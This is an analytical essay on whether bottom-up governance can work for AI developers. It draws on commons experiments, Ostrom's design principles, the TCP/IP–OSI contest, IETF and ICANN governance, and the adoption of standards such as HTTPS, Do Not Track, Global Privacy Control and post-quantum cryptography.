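*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European labs. The results in five labs met all the criteria for success set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Overall, this is good support for the original result, at least in Europe and with the same payoffs.

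According to *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), punishment by peers often causes large losses, but groups need little of it when people can move between groups and have a chance to agree on what counts as proper behaviour.

These experiments do not show that AI companies will join strict voluntary codes in large numbers. Each community's fund paid only its own members, so players who avoided sanctions also gave up their share of what the sanctioned players contributed. An AI developer that refuses to join a safety pledge gives up much less, because it can still benefit from the public trust that more careful rivals earn.

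### The effect of having voted

People who choose a rule may obey it only because they were already more cooperative. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the effect of voting from this difference between people. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four, whose members played a game in pairs. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10.

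After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would reduce the 60 points to 48. A computer then randomly determined whether the group's votes counted. If they didn't, it also randomly determined whether the fine was imposed. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

Among students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round if the vote had introduced it, and 58% if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%. In a few of the later rounds, opponents cooperated more under a fine their group had chosen than under an imposed one, partly because their partners were more cooperative, but this effect faded.

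The benefit of voting may be limited to certain situations. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the benefit in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but reports none in an experiment where participants' pay did not depend on other people's effort. Perhaps a vote helps mainly by making people confident that others will cooperate. In the Brown experiment, cooperating under the fine paid off only if the other player was at least 94% likely to do the same.

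For AI, these results suggest that giving developers a say in a rule could improve compliance among those that already favour it. They give little reason to expect that this would win over firms that opposed the rule and lost, the ones regulators would worry about most.

### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

Experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show whether self-made rules survive for years. For field evidence, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found comparable information on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how, while 11 had no organisation. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed, 18 performed well.

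Irrigation systems in Nepal allow a more direct comparison between local and state control. Ostrom reports that those run by farmers were in better repair, grew more food, and delivered more water to farmers at the far end of the canals than those run by government agencies. These differences remained after researchers controlled for environmental conditions, and researchers confirmed the farmers' advantage in a later set of 229 systems. The farmers' systems did better even though many were built with mud, stone and timber, while the agencies had used concrete and iron.

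Forest studies gave less support to either side. Among 163 forests in several countries, government-protected forests were no denser than others. Monitoring seemed to matter more than ownership. Across 178 groups of forest users, more monitoring was associated with denser forest.

State control did worst where governments could not enforce it. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised land and water, which ended the legal standing of local rules. But these countries lacked the money and staff to monitor use. According to Ostrom, resources that local people had once managed became open to anyone. This resembles the Colombian experiment on a much larger scale, except that nationalisation also removed the old rules.

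None of these field studies assigned forests or canals to different managers at random. Farmers may have kept control of the systems that were easiest to run, and statistical controls can remove only part of that bias.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom first tried to find specific rules that successful systems shared. She gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team had recorded 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource. In 1990 she proposed eight broader principles that long-lasting systems tended to follow and failed ones did not. In their revised form, they are roughly as follows:

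1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors who are users, or who answer to users, check both people's conduct and the state of the resource.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
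7. The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers, from local to wide.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that had evaluated the principles and found good empirical support for them. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112 studies. Ostrom wrote in her Nobel lecture that two-thirds of the studies confirmed the pattern.

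A third of the studies did not clearly confirm Ostrom's principles. Ostrom responded that some critics had interpreted the principles too rigidly. That may be true, but if a principle like "suits local conditions" can mean almost anything, no failed system can count as evidence against it. The principles also describe systems that have already lasted, so they don't prove that a new group would succeed by adopting them.

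### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The developers of the most capable AI models resemble these groups in some ways. There are only a few of them, and the experimental groups had only four to twelve members. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so a company that breaks a promise will face the same rivals again. Talking and making promises should therefore have some value.

The most important difference is that the people AI harms are mostly outside the group. The villagers had a reason to collect less firewood because they all used the water they were polluting. If the damage had reached only a village downstream, each of the eight would have earned most by collecting for the full eight months, and talking would have given them no financial reason to stop. Self-governance among AI developers is more plausible for harms that also hurt the industry, such as an accident that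 makes customers distrust every company's models.

AI developers' conduct is also harder to observe. The players in Ostrom's experiments learned after every round how much the group had put into the pool, and they could scold whoever had broken the agreement even without knowing who it was. AI companies have no similar measure of how carefully their rivals have tested a model. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, found that people's willingness to let a central authority punish depended partly on how well they could see what others contributed. Companies that cannot check on each other may have reason to want an outside inspector.

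An AI company that expects to gain billions from releasing a model early also faces a much stronger temptation than the Colombian villagers, who earned a little more than a day's minimum wage, or the Brown students, who earned about $25. Even within Ostrom's experiments, players cooperated less when the temptation was greater. When players could talk, those with 10 tokens earned nearly the maximum and broke their promises 5% of the time, while those with 25 tokens earned 62% of the maximum and broke their promises 13% of the time.

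Players in the silent games also learned by overshooting. They repeatedly put more into the pool until returns collapsed, then cut back. A fishery can sometimes recover from overuse, but a release of dangerous model weights may be impossible to undo.

Supporters of self-governance can answer many of these objections with Ostrom's eighth principle. She wanted local groups to keep making their own rules within a polycentric system, in which larger bodies would settle conflicts, gather scientific knowledge, monitor local groups and regulate global resources. Cosmos Institute's proposal for AI has a similar structure, with bodies in each field governing most uses and states handling dangerous capabilities.

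Nesting is a reasonable answer, but it means abandoning the idea that developers could govern themselves alone. The third principle does too, since most people affected by AI are not developers and would need a part in making the rules. The evidence for nesting is also weaker than the evidence for local rules. None of the four experiments had more than one layer of governance, and the upper layers would need power over companies that never agreed to the rules.

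## How the internet's core protocols were chosen and governed

People who want bottom-up rules for AI cite the internet more often than fisheries or laboratory games. The internet's core is a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives machines addresses and routes packets (small blocks of data) between networks. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure the data arrives complete and in order.

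In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula and TCP/IP co-designer Vint Cerf write that TCP/IP beat a more elaborate rival because it was lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy anywhere. They credit the IETF's open process with driving global adoption and want an "IETF for AI". The history supports their point about simplicity, but they leave out the US Defense Department, which funded the development of TCP/IP and ordered users of its own network to adopt it.

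### The contest with OSI

In the early 1970s, engineers disagreed about how to link computer networks. IBM and several European telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection before any data moves, as in a telephone call. The French engineer Louis Pouzin had designed datagrams, packets that travel separately without a connection. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how an international group of researchers, chaired by Cerf, agreed on a protocol for datagram networks in 1975. They submitted it to the CCITT, the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards, where telecom engineers rejected it as too risky and untested.

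Cerf resigned and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. They had already published a design that drew on Pouzin's, and they now developed it within a small community of ARPA contractors, where no telephone company could block it.

Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a nongovernmental body that sets standards for many industries. In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed what became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of protocols that would let different makers' computers work together. They did so partly to help other firms compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies.

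The OSI committee began with a plan that divided communication into seven layers, from cables up to applications such as email. Smaller committees then wrote protocols for each layer, and every proposal had to pass through four formal stages. Dozens of delegates from ten countries, all with market interests to protect, attended the first full meeting in 1978. IBM's representatives steered the discussion to suit their company. ISO's computer experts allied with the CCITT's engineers, who still wanted virtual circuits. The allies put both sides' designs into OSI, which made it larger and more complicated.

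The internet's engineers built and tested their protocols while still writing them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) contrasts this with OSI's aim of complete, formal specifications before any implementations existed. Dave Crocker, who managed the development of commercial software for both suites, recalls in *OSI* (2013) that engineers on both sides arrived with long lists of requirements. OSI's engineers tried to satisfy all the lists at once, while the internet's engineers looked for what the lists had in common and delivered that early.

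Governments mostly backed OSI. The European Economic Community and national governments in Europe, North America and Asia invested heavily in it. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department, which had funded TCP/IP, move gradually to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

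But there was little working OSI software to buy. When Crocker's team asked customers what help they would need moving from TCP/IP to OSI, they said they needed help moving the other way. One customer was ISO itself, whose IT manager told Crocker that only TCP/IP could meet the organisation's needs. By the early 1990s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, many ISO committees were coordinating their OSI work by email over TCP/IP.

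Price also mattered, because anyone could implement the internet protocols for free, while network equipment makers had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. TCP/IP had a head start as well. In *OSI*, Noel Chiappa (2013) argues that TCP/IP's installed base was a major reason OSI failed, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Once the World Wide Web began to spread in 1993, replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible, and governments let their OSI mandates fade. A few parts of OSI survived, including the format of the digital certificates that internet security still depends on.

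### How bottom-up the winner was

Neither TCP/IP nor its rival OSI fits well into the usual account, in which bottom-up governance beat top-down governance. Computer companies started OSI, a voluntary standards body wrote it, and governments were involved mainly as buyers. TCP/IP was developed within a military research programme. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on the ARPANET, its research network, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. ARPA and another defence agency had also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix.

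The 1983 switch to TCP/IP was a central order, although it bound only the users of one network. It worked, while the federal order to buy OSI products failed. The outcomes probably differed because ARPA controlled the network and had working software ready. The Department of Commerce could tell agencies what to buy but couldn't ensure that good products were available. This suggests that a mandate can speed up the adoption of a standard that already works, but is a poor way to create one.

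Russell goes further, arguing that openness helped kill OSI. ISO's rules let any interested party take part in the design, including companies that gained from delay. Delegates even argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". In a 2014 book, he added that the internet's engineers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department, and so could move faster than people who had to reconcile many competing interests.

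Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, replies that although funding was central, most decisions required agreement among highly independent participants, with ARPA sometimes intervening at important moments. He also disputes that OSI was the more open project. In his account, OSI tightly restricted participation and charged for its documents, whereas anyone could read the internet's specifications and, from about 1987, help write them.

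Russell and Crocker seem to describe different kinds of openness. OSI was open to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including rivals who wanted incompatible things. The internet project was open to individuals who could read a specification and write code, but only after ARPA's contractors had settled the basic design. Russell's argument is therefore stronger for the years when people chose TCP/IP, and Crocker's for the years when they extended it.

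### What one contest can show

TCP/IP was simpler than OSI, worked earlier, cost nothing to use, and had both a rich sponsor and a looser way of making decisions. A single contest can't show which of these advantages mattered most, and some might have been enough without the others. The IETF's procedures can't explain the original choice of TCP/IP, because the IETF was founded in 1986, three years after the ARPANET switched to it.

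Pouzin's own network, Cyclades, used the datagram design that Cerf and Kahn drew on, and its engineers were just as committed to it. But Pouzin publicly attacked the French telephone authority, and between 1975 and 1978 the government withdrew the project's funding. A good design and capable engineers were evidently not enough without a patron. The comparison with the United States is only suggestive, since the two countries differed in many other ways.

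Four conditions helped bottom-up governance of the internet succeed. The most important was that compatibility benefited everyone who adopted the protocol. A university that installed TCP/IP could immediately exchange data with every other site that used it, so nobody had to police compliance. The engineers also had a patron that paid for years of development without expecting a profit. They were a small group of experts, most of whom could judge one another's work. Finally, the early stakes were low, because the managers of the subsidised main network barred commercial traffic until 1992. Companies had little reason to fight over the protocols, and mistakes did little harm. However, designers also neglected security, which was expensive to add later.

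AI meets these conditions only in part. Protocols that connect AI agents to other software offer similar gains from compatibility, and Bucknall and colleagues expect them to spread similarly. A rule requiring safety tests before release offers a developer no such gain. The developers of advanced AI are few and expert, but they compete for enormous revenues and get most of their money from investors and customers rather than from a public agency willing to wait for results. The contest with OSI is therefore good evidence for letting engineers write rules on how AI systems connect, but weak evidence for letting them decide how safe those systems must be.

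### How the IETF makes a standard

ARPA's community of researchers grew into the IETF, which opened to all interested individuals within two years of its founding. It has no formal membership, and governments have no reserved seats. A proposal usually becomes a standard in five steps:

1. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, a working document that sets out a proposal, and submit it for public comment. People take part as individuals, even if an employer pays for their time.
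2. A working group on the subject, which meets mostly by public mailing list, decides whether to adopt the draft.
3. The group revises the draft until its chair judges that there is rough consensus. The chair may ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal, and must make sure that someone has addressed the objections.
4. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a panel of senior engineers, reviews the text and approves it for publication as a Request for Comments (RFC). A published RFC never changes, but a later one can replace it.
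5. The specification normally starts as a "proposed standard". *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020) explains that it can become a full Internet Standard only when several implementations exist and work with one another.

Khare, Karan and colleagues report in *The Web We Weave* that working groups adopt about 20% of drafts and that about 75% of those become RFCs, so roughly 15% of all drafts do. Rough consensus, which Crocker defines as "strongly dominant agreement", also makes it harder for a minority to block a decision. Crocker says that OSI's committees sought unanimity instead.

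The procedure is no longer quick. Colin Perkins (2024) found that the median time to publish a document rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The RFC Editor, which publishes the documents, issued a study of a sample from 2018 in which the average RFC took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in working groups. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that as protocols took longer to produce, they also grew more complex. Open technical bodies can become as slow as legislatures once their subject is complicated and many people depend on the result.

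### How IETF participants choose and remove leaders

How the IETF holds leaders to account matters partly because of a revolt in July 1992. The internet was outgrowing its addressing system, and the Internet Activities Board, then its senior technical body, recommended a protocol from OSI. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In Russell's account, they threw out their leaders because they were prejudiced against anything from OSI. Crocker, who was on the steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and says people were angry because the board chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the options.

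At the same meeting, the engineer David Clark made the remark that became the IETF's unofficial creed: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." Rather than electing its leaders, the IETF has a Nominating Committee of ten people, drawn at random from eligible volunteers, appoint them. One way to qualify is to have attended three of the last five meetings. The committee serves for a year and fills posts on the steering group, on the Internet Architecture Board, which sets long-term technical direction, and on the board of the company that handles the IETF's money.

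Twenty eligible participants can also petition to remove a leader. The IETF then forms a new committee in the same way to hear the case, and the committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

A random draw makes it hard for one company to pick the leadership, though a company can improve its odds by sending many employees to meetings. Most industry bodies have weaker safeguards. At the Agentic AI Foundation, for instance, which now oversees the main protocols for AI agents, the largest corporate members appoint most of the governing board.

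### Who has influence in the IETF

Open participation has not produced equal influence. Khare and colleagues analysed about 2.1 million emails sent to the IETF's public lists between 2000 and 2019, and ranked participants by how often they linked other people in the network of replies. The most influential 10% sent almost 44% of the emails. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such people also wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019.

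These figures do not prove capture, because people who do more work in a volunteer organisation will naturally write more of its documents, and the most influential participants also tended to be the most experienced. Influence has also spread out somewhat. Removing about the top 5% of participants would have cut the largest connected group by more than half in 2000–2004, but doing so in 2015–2019 would have required removing the top 15%. However, newcomers took longer and longer to reach the top tenth of participants.

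Employers' influence is a greater concern, because many of the most influential participants work for a few prominent organisations. Technology companies pay some employees to work on standards full time, and critics argue that these employees participate as individuals only in name. Others object to the IETF's culture, in which "confrontational working practices" can drive away people from non-profit organisations. Neither problem involves breaking a formal rule, so changing the rules on participation may do little to solve either. Paying people without a corporate sponsor for their time would probably help more.

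The IETF therefore does well on technical knowledge and less well on accountability to the public. Weaker accountability may be tolerable for a protocol that moves packets, because few people outside the profession have strong views on its details. It would be much harder to defend for a rule on which job applicants an AI system may reject.

### ICANN and the question of who decides

Some internet resources need a single authority, because two websites can't share one name. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. The United States proposed this kind of arrangement in 1997 and set it up the following year. ICANN governs mostly through contracts. A company that wants to run a new ending for web addresses, such as .africa, needs ICANN to add the ending to the root zone, the master list of endings,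 so ICANN can impose conditions on unwilling companies without a law.

The US government oversaw ICANN through a contract. A 1998 policy paper called for this oversight to end by September 2000, but it lasted until October 2016. Milton Mueller, who has written a history of ICANN, explained the delay and the eventual end in a speech published on the Internet Governance Project's website (2024). ICANN's early years were so troubled that in 2002 its president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. The United States later opposed other governments' attempts to gain more power over the internet while keeping a unique role for itself. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance made that position harder to defend, and in 2014 the Department of Commerce announced that it would end its oversight.

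ICANN is now the standard example of a multi-stakeholder process, but Mueller points out that its founders never used the term and usually spoke of privatisation. Supporters adopted the multi-stakeholder label between 2002 and 2005, when governments at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society challenged ICANN's right to make policy. The label sounded less threatening to states because it suggested that everyone had a place. Mueller objects that it obscures who decides. At ICANN, private actors make the policy and governments advise them, which is very different from a government consulting companies and charities before making its own decision.

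Attendance figures can show broad participation, but they likewise don't show how much influence participants had. *ICANN86 Readout* (2026), by eco, a German internet industry association, reports more than 1,300 participants from 124 countries and territories at ICANN's 2026 meeting in Seville.

ICANN's narrow remit is probably its greatest strength. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate content, so it doesn't have to settle disputes over speech or politics. But critics say it does not answer for its mistakes. Sophia Bekele (2026), in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, counts more than a dozen independent reviews that aggrieved parties have requested since 2012. The company Dot Registry won its review, and ICANN had to pay it $235,000 in fees, but the company's applications for domain endings such as .inc still failed. Bekele has a personal interest, since she led an unsuccessful bid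 for .africa and won a review of her own. Her cases suggest that winning a review may not lead to a remedy, but they don't show that ICANN usually decides wrongly.

Mueller doubts that anyone could copy ICANN for AI, because AI has no equivalent of the root zone. Every network operator wants the same list of names, so even rivals have a reason to accept one coordinator. AI developers have less reason to agree, and governments that see AI as a source of military power have less still. Control over advanced chips or large data centres could give a regulator some leverage, but companies would comply because they had to rather than because they wanted a common system.

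### The UN's 2025 review

The dispute over the role of governments returned in 2025, when the UN reviewed the results of the World Summit. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirms that internet governance must remain global and multi-stakeholder. It also makes the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting for discussion that began after the summit, a permanent UN body. Israel Rosas's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025), written for the Internet Society, which supports the existing model, calls this a significant victory.

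The document endorses multi-stakeholder governance, but it was largely the product of bargaining between states. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that governments challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs in a late draft and that the United States said it could not support the document. The president of the General Assembly then worked out a compromise overnight, and governments adopted it without a vote on 17 December 2025. Companies and civil society groups had commented on earlier drafts, but governments excluded them from the final talks, even as silent observers.

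Russia and some developing countries wanted a separate track in which governments would negotiate recommendations. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), members of the G77, a group of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly shape decisions that affect their own. The compromise was to ask the forum to set up a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part. It is unclear how much influence participants from outside government will have.

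*As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) draws lessons for AI from this history, and was written shortly before the dialogue's first meeting, due in Geneva in July 2026. It praises the World Summit process for avoiding a global treaty and leaving standards to existing bodies, but criticises it for producing few concrete results and little accountability. These strengths and weaknesses are hard to separate. Governments that disagree on most issues can support a permanent forum partly because it can't require them to do anything. A similar forum for AI could spread knowledge and give poorer countries a hearing, but it would have no power over a developer or government that ignored it.

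## Internet standards that spread slowly or failed

The engineers who built the internet had more trouble getting people to adopt later standards, especially those meant to improve security or privacy. Some good standards took twenty years to spread, and at least one failed completely. The obstacle was often economic, because adopters paid immediately, while the benefit depended on what others did or went mostly to other people.

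### Why a good standard can stall

Suppose ten networks are deciding whether to install a new standard. Installing it costs a network 6 units and can give each of the other nine a benefit of 1 unit. Some standards, such as a new way of connecting, benefit only the other networks that install them, while others, such as a filter that stops a network from passing on malicious traffic, benefit all the other networks.

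| Other networks that have adopted | Gain from adopting | Gain from holding out, if only adopters benefit | Gain from holding out, if everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

In both cases, each of the ten networks gains 3 if they all adopt and nothing if none do. When only adopters benefit, the first network to adopt loses 6, but once seven have adopted, the other three gain by joining them. A temporary subsidy or a single order can be enough to get adoption started, and nobody has a reason to drop the standard afterwards. ARPA's order to switch the ARPANET to TCP/IP in 1983 worked this way.

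When a standard benefits every network, including those that don't adopt it, each network is better off by 6 if it doesn't adopt, however many others do. Networks will drop the standard as soon as a temporary push ends, so they need a lasting reason to keep it, such as a penalty of more than 6. Cheaper tools reduce the penalty required. If free software cut the cost of adopting to 1, any penalty above 1 would be enough.

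### Four slow standards

The table covers four internet standards. The figures for IPv6 and DNSSEC come from Bucknall and colleagues. Those for HTTPS and RPKI are 2025 data from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, as reported by Heise's *Cloudflare Report* and the marketing news site PPC Land. Each figure measures something different, so the comparison is rough.

| Standard | What it does | Published | Adoption |
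|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and checks that the site is genuine | 2000 | Over 95% of connections, 2025 |
| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses than the older IPv4 | 1998 | About 50% of users, 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Signs entries in the directory of domain names, so that computers can detect forged ones | 2005 | Below 10%, 2026 |
| RPKI | Certifies which network may announce a route to a block of addresses | 2012 | 53.9% of IPv4 routes, 2025 |

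IPv6 is the clearest case of a standard that is hard to get adopted. It isn't compatible with IPv4, so early adopters must pay to run both systems to reach everyone who hasn't switched. Networks also found a cheaper way to cope with the shortage of IPv4 addresses, which was to have many devices share one. Heise reports that even where both systems are available, IPv6 carries less than a third of requests worldwide, though more than two-thirds in India.

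DNSSEC needs two groups to act. A company that signs its domain gets little protection unless the operators of the servers that look up names check the signatures, and those operators gain little from checking while few domains are signed. RPKI has a similar problem. A network operator can register its own routes, but it depends on other operators to reject false announcements. Operators that reject them protect their own users to some extent, but much of the benefit goes to the rightful holder of the addresses.

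### What moved HTTPS

HTTPS also spread slowly at first. Its technical parts were ready by the late 1990s, but for years sites used it mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all. A site had to buy a certificate to prove its identity, and installing one was difficult even for people with technical knowledge. Visitors bore most of the risk of an unencrypted connection, so small sites had little reason to adopt HTTPS.

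Three measures changed this. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened to the public in late 2015, gave away certificates and automated their installation. Browser makers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and by July 2018 Google's Chrome was labelling all of them "Not secure". The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Free certificates cut the cost of adopting HTTPS, while warnings could drive visitors away from sites that had not adopted it. The example of the ten networks suggests this combination for a standard that mainly benefits others. The federal order directly bound only government sites, and the two private measures reached far more websites. Because the three measures overlapped, nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

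That makes HTTPS a success for private governance, but not quite for voluntary adoption. A few browser makers could penalize millions of site owners who had no say in the decision. The payment card industry had done something similar by contract. Both had power over unwilling parties without a statute, and neither was accountable to them as a legislature is.

HTTPS use is close to universal. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that between 98% and 99% of human web requests were encrypted in the summer of 2026. China was an outlier at about 87%, although Cloudflare sees relatively little of its traffic. The same analysis found more than 283,000 domains with broken certificates, so even a widely adopted standard isn't always implemented correctly.

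### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to every website to show that its user didn't want to be tracked. Researchers built a prototype in 2009, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission supported the idea in 2010, and the main browsers soon offered it as a setting. But the signal couldn't block anything itself, so it worked only if websites and advertising companies chose to obey it, and nobody had settled what obeying it meant.

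In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, set up a working group to decide. Browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics all took part, so the process was fully multi-stakeholder. They could not agree on what "tracking" was. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people's activity across websites. Advertisers were willing to stop using this data to target advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for other purposes, such as measuring how well advertisements worked.

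Browser defaults caused a second dispute. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless users turned it off. Advertisers had been prepared to honour the signal when a minority of people chose to send it, but they objected that a default reflected Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. Their main American trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, told its members that they could ignore signals sent by default. An editor of the draft standard changed the settings of Apache, a widely used web server program, so that it ignored the signal from Microsoft's browser.

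Both sides had a point about defaults, because most people never change their settings. A signal that is off by default will miss many people who object to tracking, while one that is on by default will include many who have never thought about it. A legislature could have settled the question by choosing a default, but the working group could not make the losing side accept a decision.

The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in September 2013. The W3C closed it in January 2019, noting that too few companies had adopted the standard. Soon afterwards, Apple removed the anti-tracking setting from its Safari browser because websites could use it as one more detail to help identify a person.

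Settling the quarrel over definitions would probably not have prevented the failure. A website that obeyed the signal gave up advertising revenue while its visitors got the benefit, and that would have been true however many other websites obeyed. Advertisers also had little need for an agreement, because without one they could carry on as before, and consensus is a poor way to make rules when one side prefers having no rule. In a dispute over how to connect computers, by contrast, failure to agree leaves everyone without a connection.

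### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched in October 2020, is technically very similar to Do Not Track. In both, the browser sends websites a short signal. The main difference is that Californian law defines what the Global Privacy Control signal means and requires businesses to act on it.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for certain kinds of advertising. State regulations require businesses covered by the act to treat a signal such as Global Privacy Control as a valid request. The statute defines which sales and sharing must stop, so the requirement avoids the W3C group's argument over the word "tracking". Colorado and Connecticut also require businesses to honour such signals.

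California has enforced the rule. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, $1.35 million for violations that included ignoring the signal. That month, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared not to comply.

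These cases show that ignoring the signal can be expensive, which was never true of Do Not Track, but they don't show how many businesses obey it. Users can't easily tell whether a website has stopped selling their data, and the penalties are small for large retailers, so some firms may still ignore the signal. The legal duty is a necessary improvement, but regulators need to check websites regularly to enforce it.

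A California law signed in October 2025 will also require browsers to offer an opt-out setting from January 2027. Users will still have to turn it on, which fits the advertisers' view that the signal should reflect a person's own choice.

Global Privacy Control combines bottom-up and top-down governance. Private groups designed the signal and can improve it without waiting for a legislature, while the state decided what businesses must do for people who use it.

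### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

The internet is now going through another change of standards, the move to post-quantum cryptography, and the outcome is still uncertain. Much of today's encryption relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, which experts expect to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

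A government agency chose the new standards, but through an open international competition. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals in 2016, and anyone could submit a method or try to find flaws in someone else's. Eight of the original 82 submissions reached the final round. NIST selected four in 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024.

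NIST's competition took eight years because cryptographers come to trust a method by trying to break it and failing. Open criticism can also work quickly. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen published an apparent new quantum attack on mathematics closely related to some of the new standards, and other experts found a fatal error in it within ten days. The competition drew on knowledge that no single agency had, but NIST could still make the final decision, whereas the W3C's working group on Do Not Track never had anyone who could.

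#### Fast and slow adopters

A secure connection needs separate upgrades to key agreement, in which a browser and a server settle on a shared secret, and to digital signatures, which prove that the server is genuine. Key agreement is more urgent because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have the means. It is also much easier to replace.

Post-quantum key agreement has spread far faster than HTTPS did. Cloudflare turned it on by default in October 2022, and use grew rapidly once browser makers did the same. It protected more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare by late October 2025 and over 65% by April 2026. Cloudflare (2026) cautioned that month that it still had to upgrade authentication, which depends on signatures. Ordinary users didn't have to do anything, and early adopters lost little because a browser with the new method can still use the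 old one to reach a server that hasn't changed.

Website owners have adopted post-quantum key agreement more slowly than browser makers. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for September 2026: about 70% of browser traffic arriving at its network used post-quantum key agreement, but only about 15% of its customers' own servers supported it. The first figure counts requests and the second counts servers, so the gap between them isn't the share of visits that lose protection along the way. It still suggests that a standard spreads faster when a few browser makers can adopt it for all their users than when each server's owner has to act.

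Governments have set deadlines for the systems they control or pay for. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order from June, requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order also calls for a rule requiring certain government contractors to follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030. It offers private operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, help with planning but sets no deadline for them.

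#### The warnings of December 2026

The timetable then became more urgent. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, though officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called on organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible", according to news reports quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The next day, Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline for the switch forward from 2029 to 2027.

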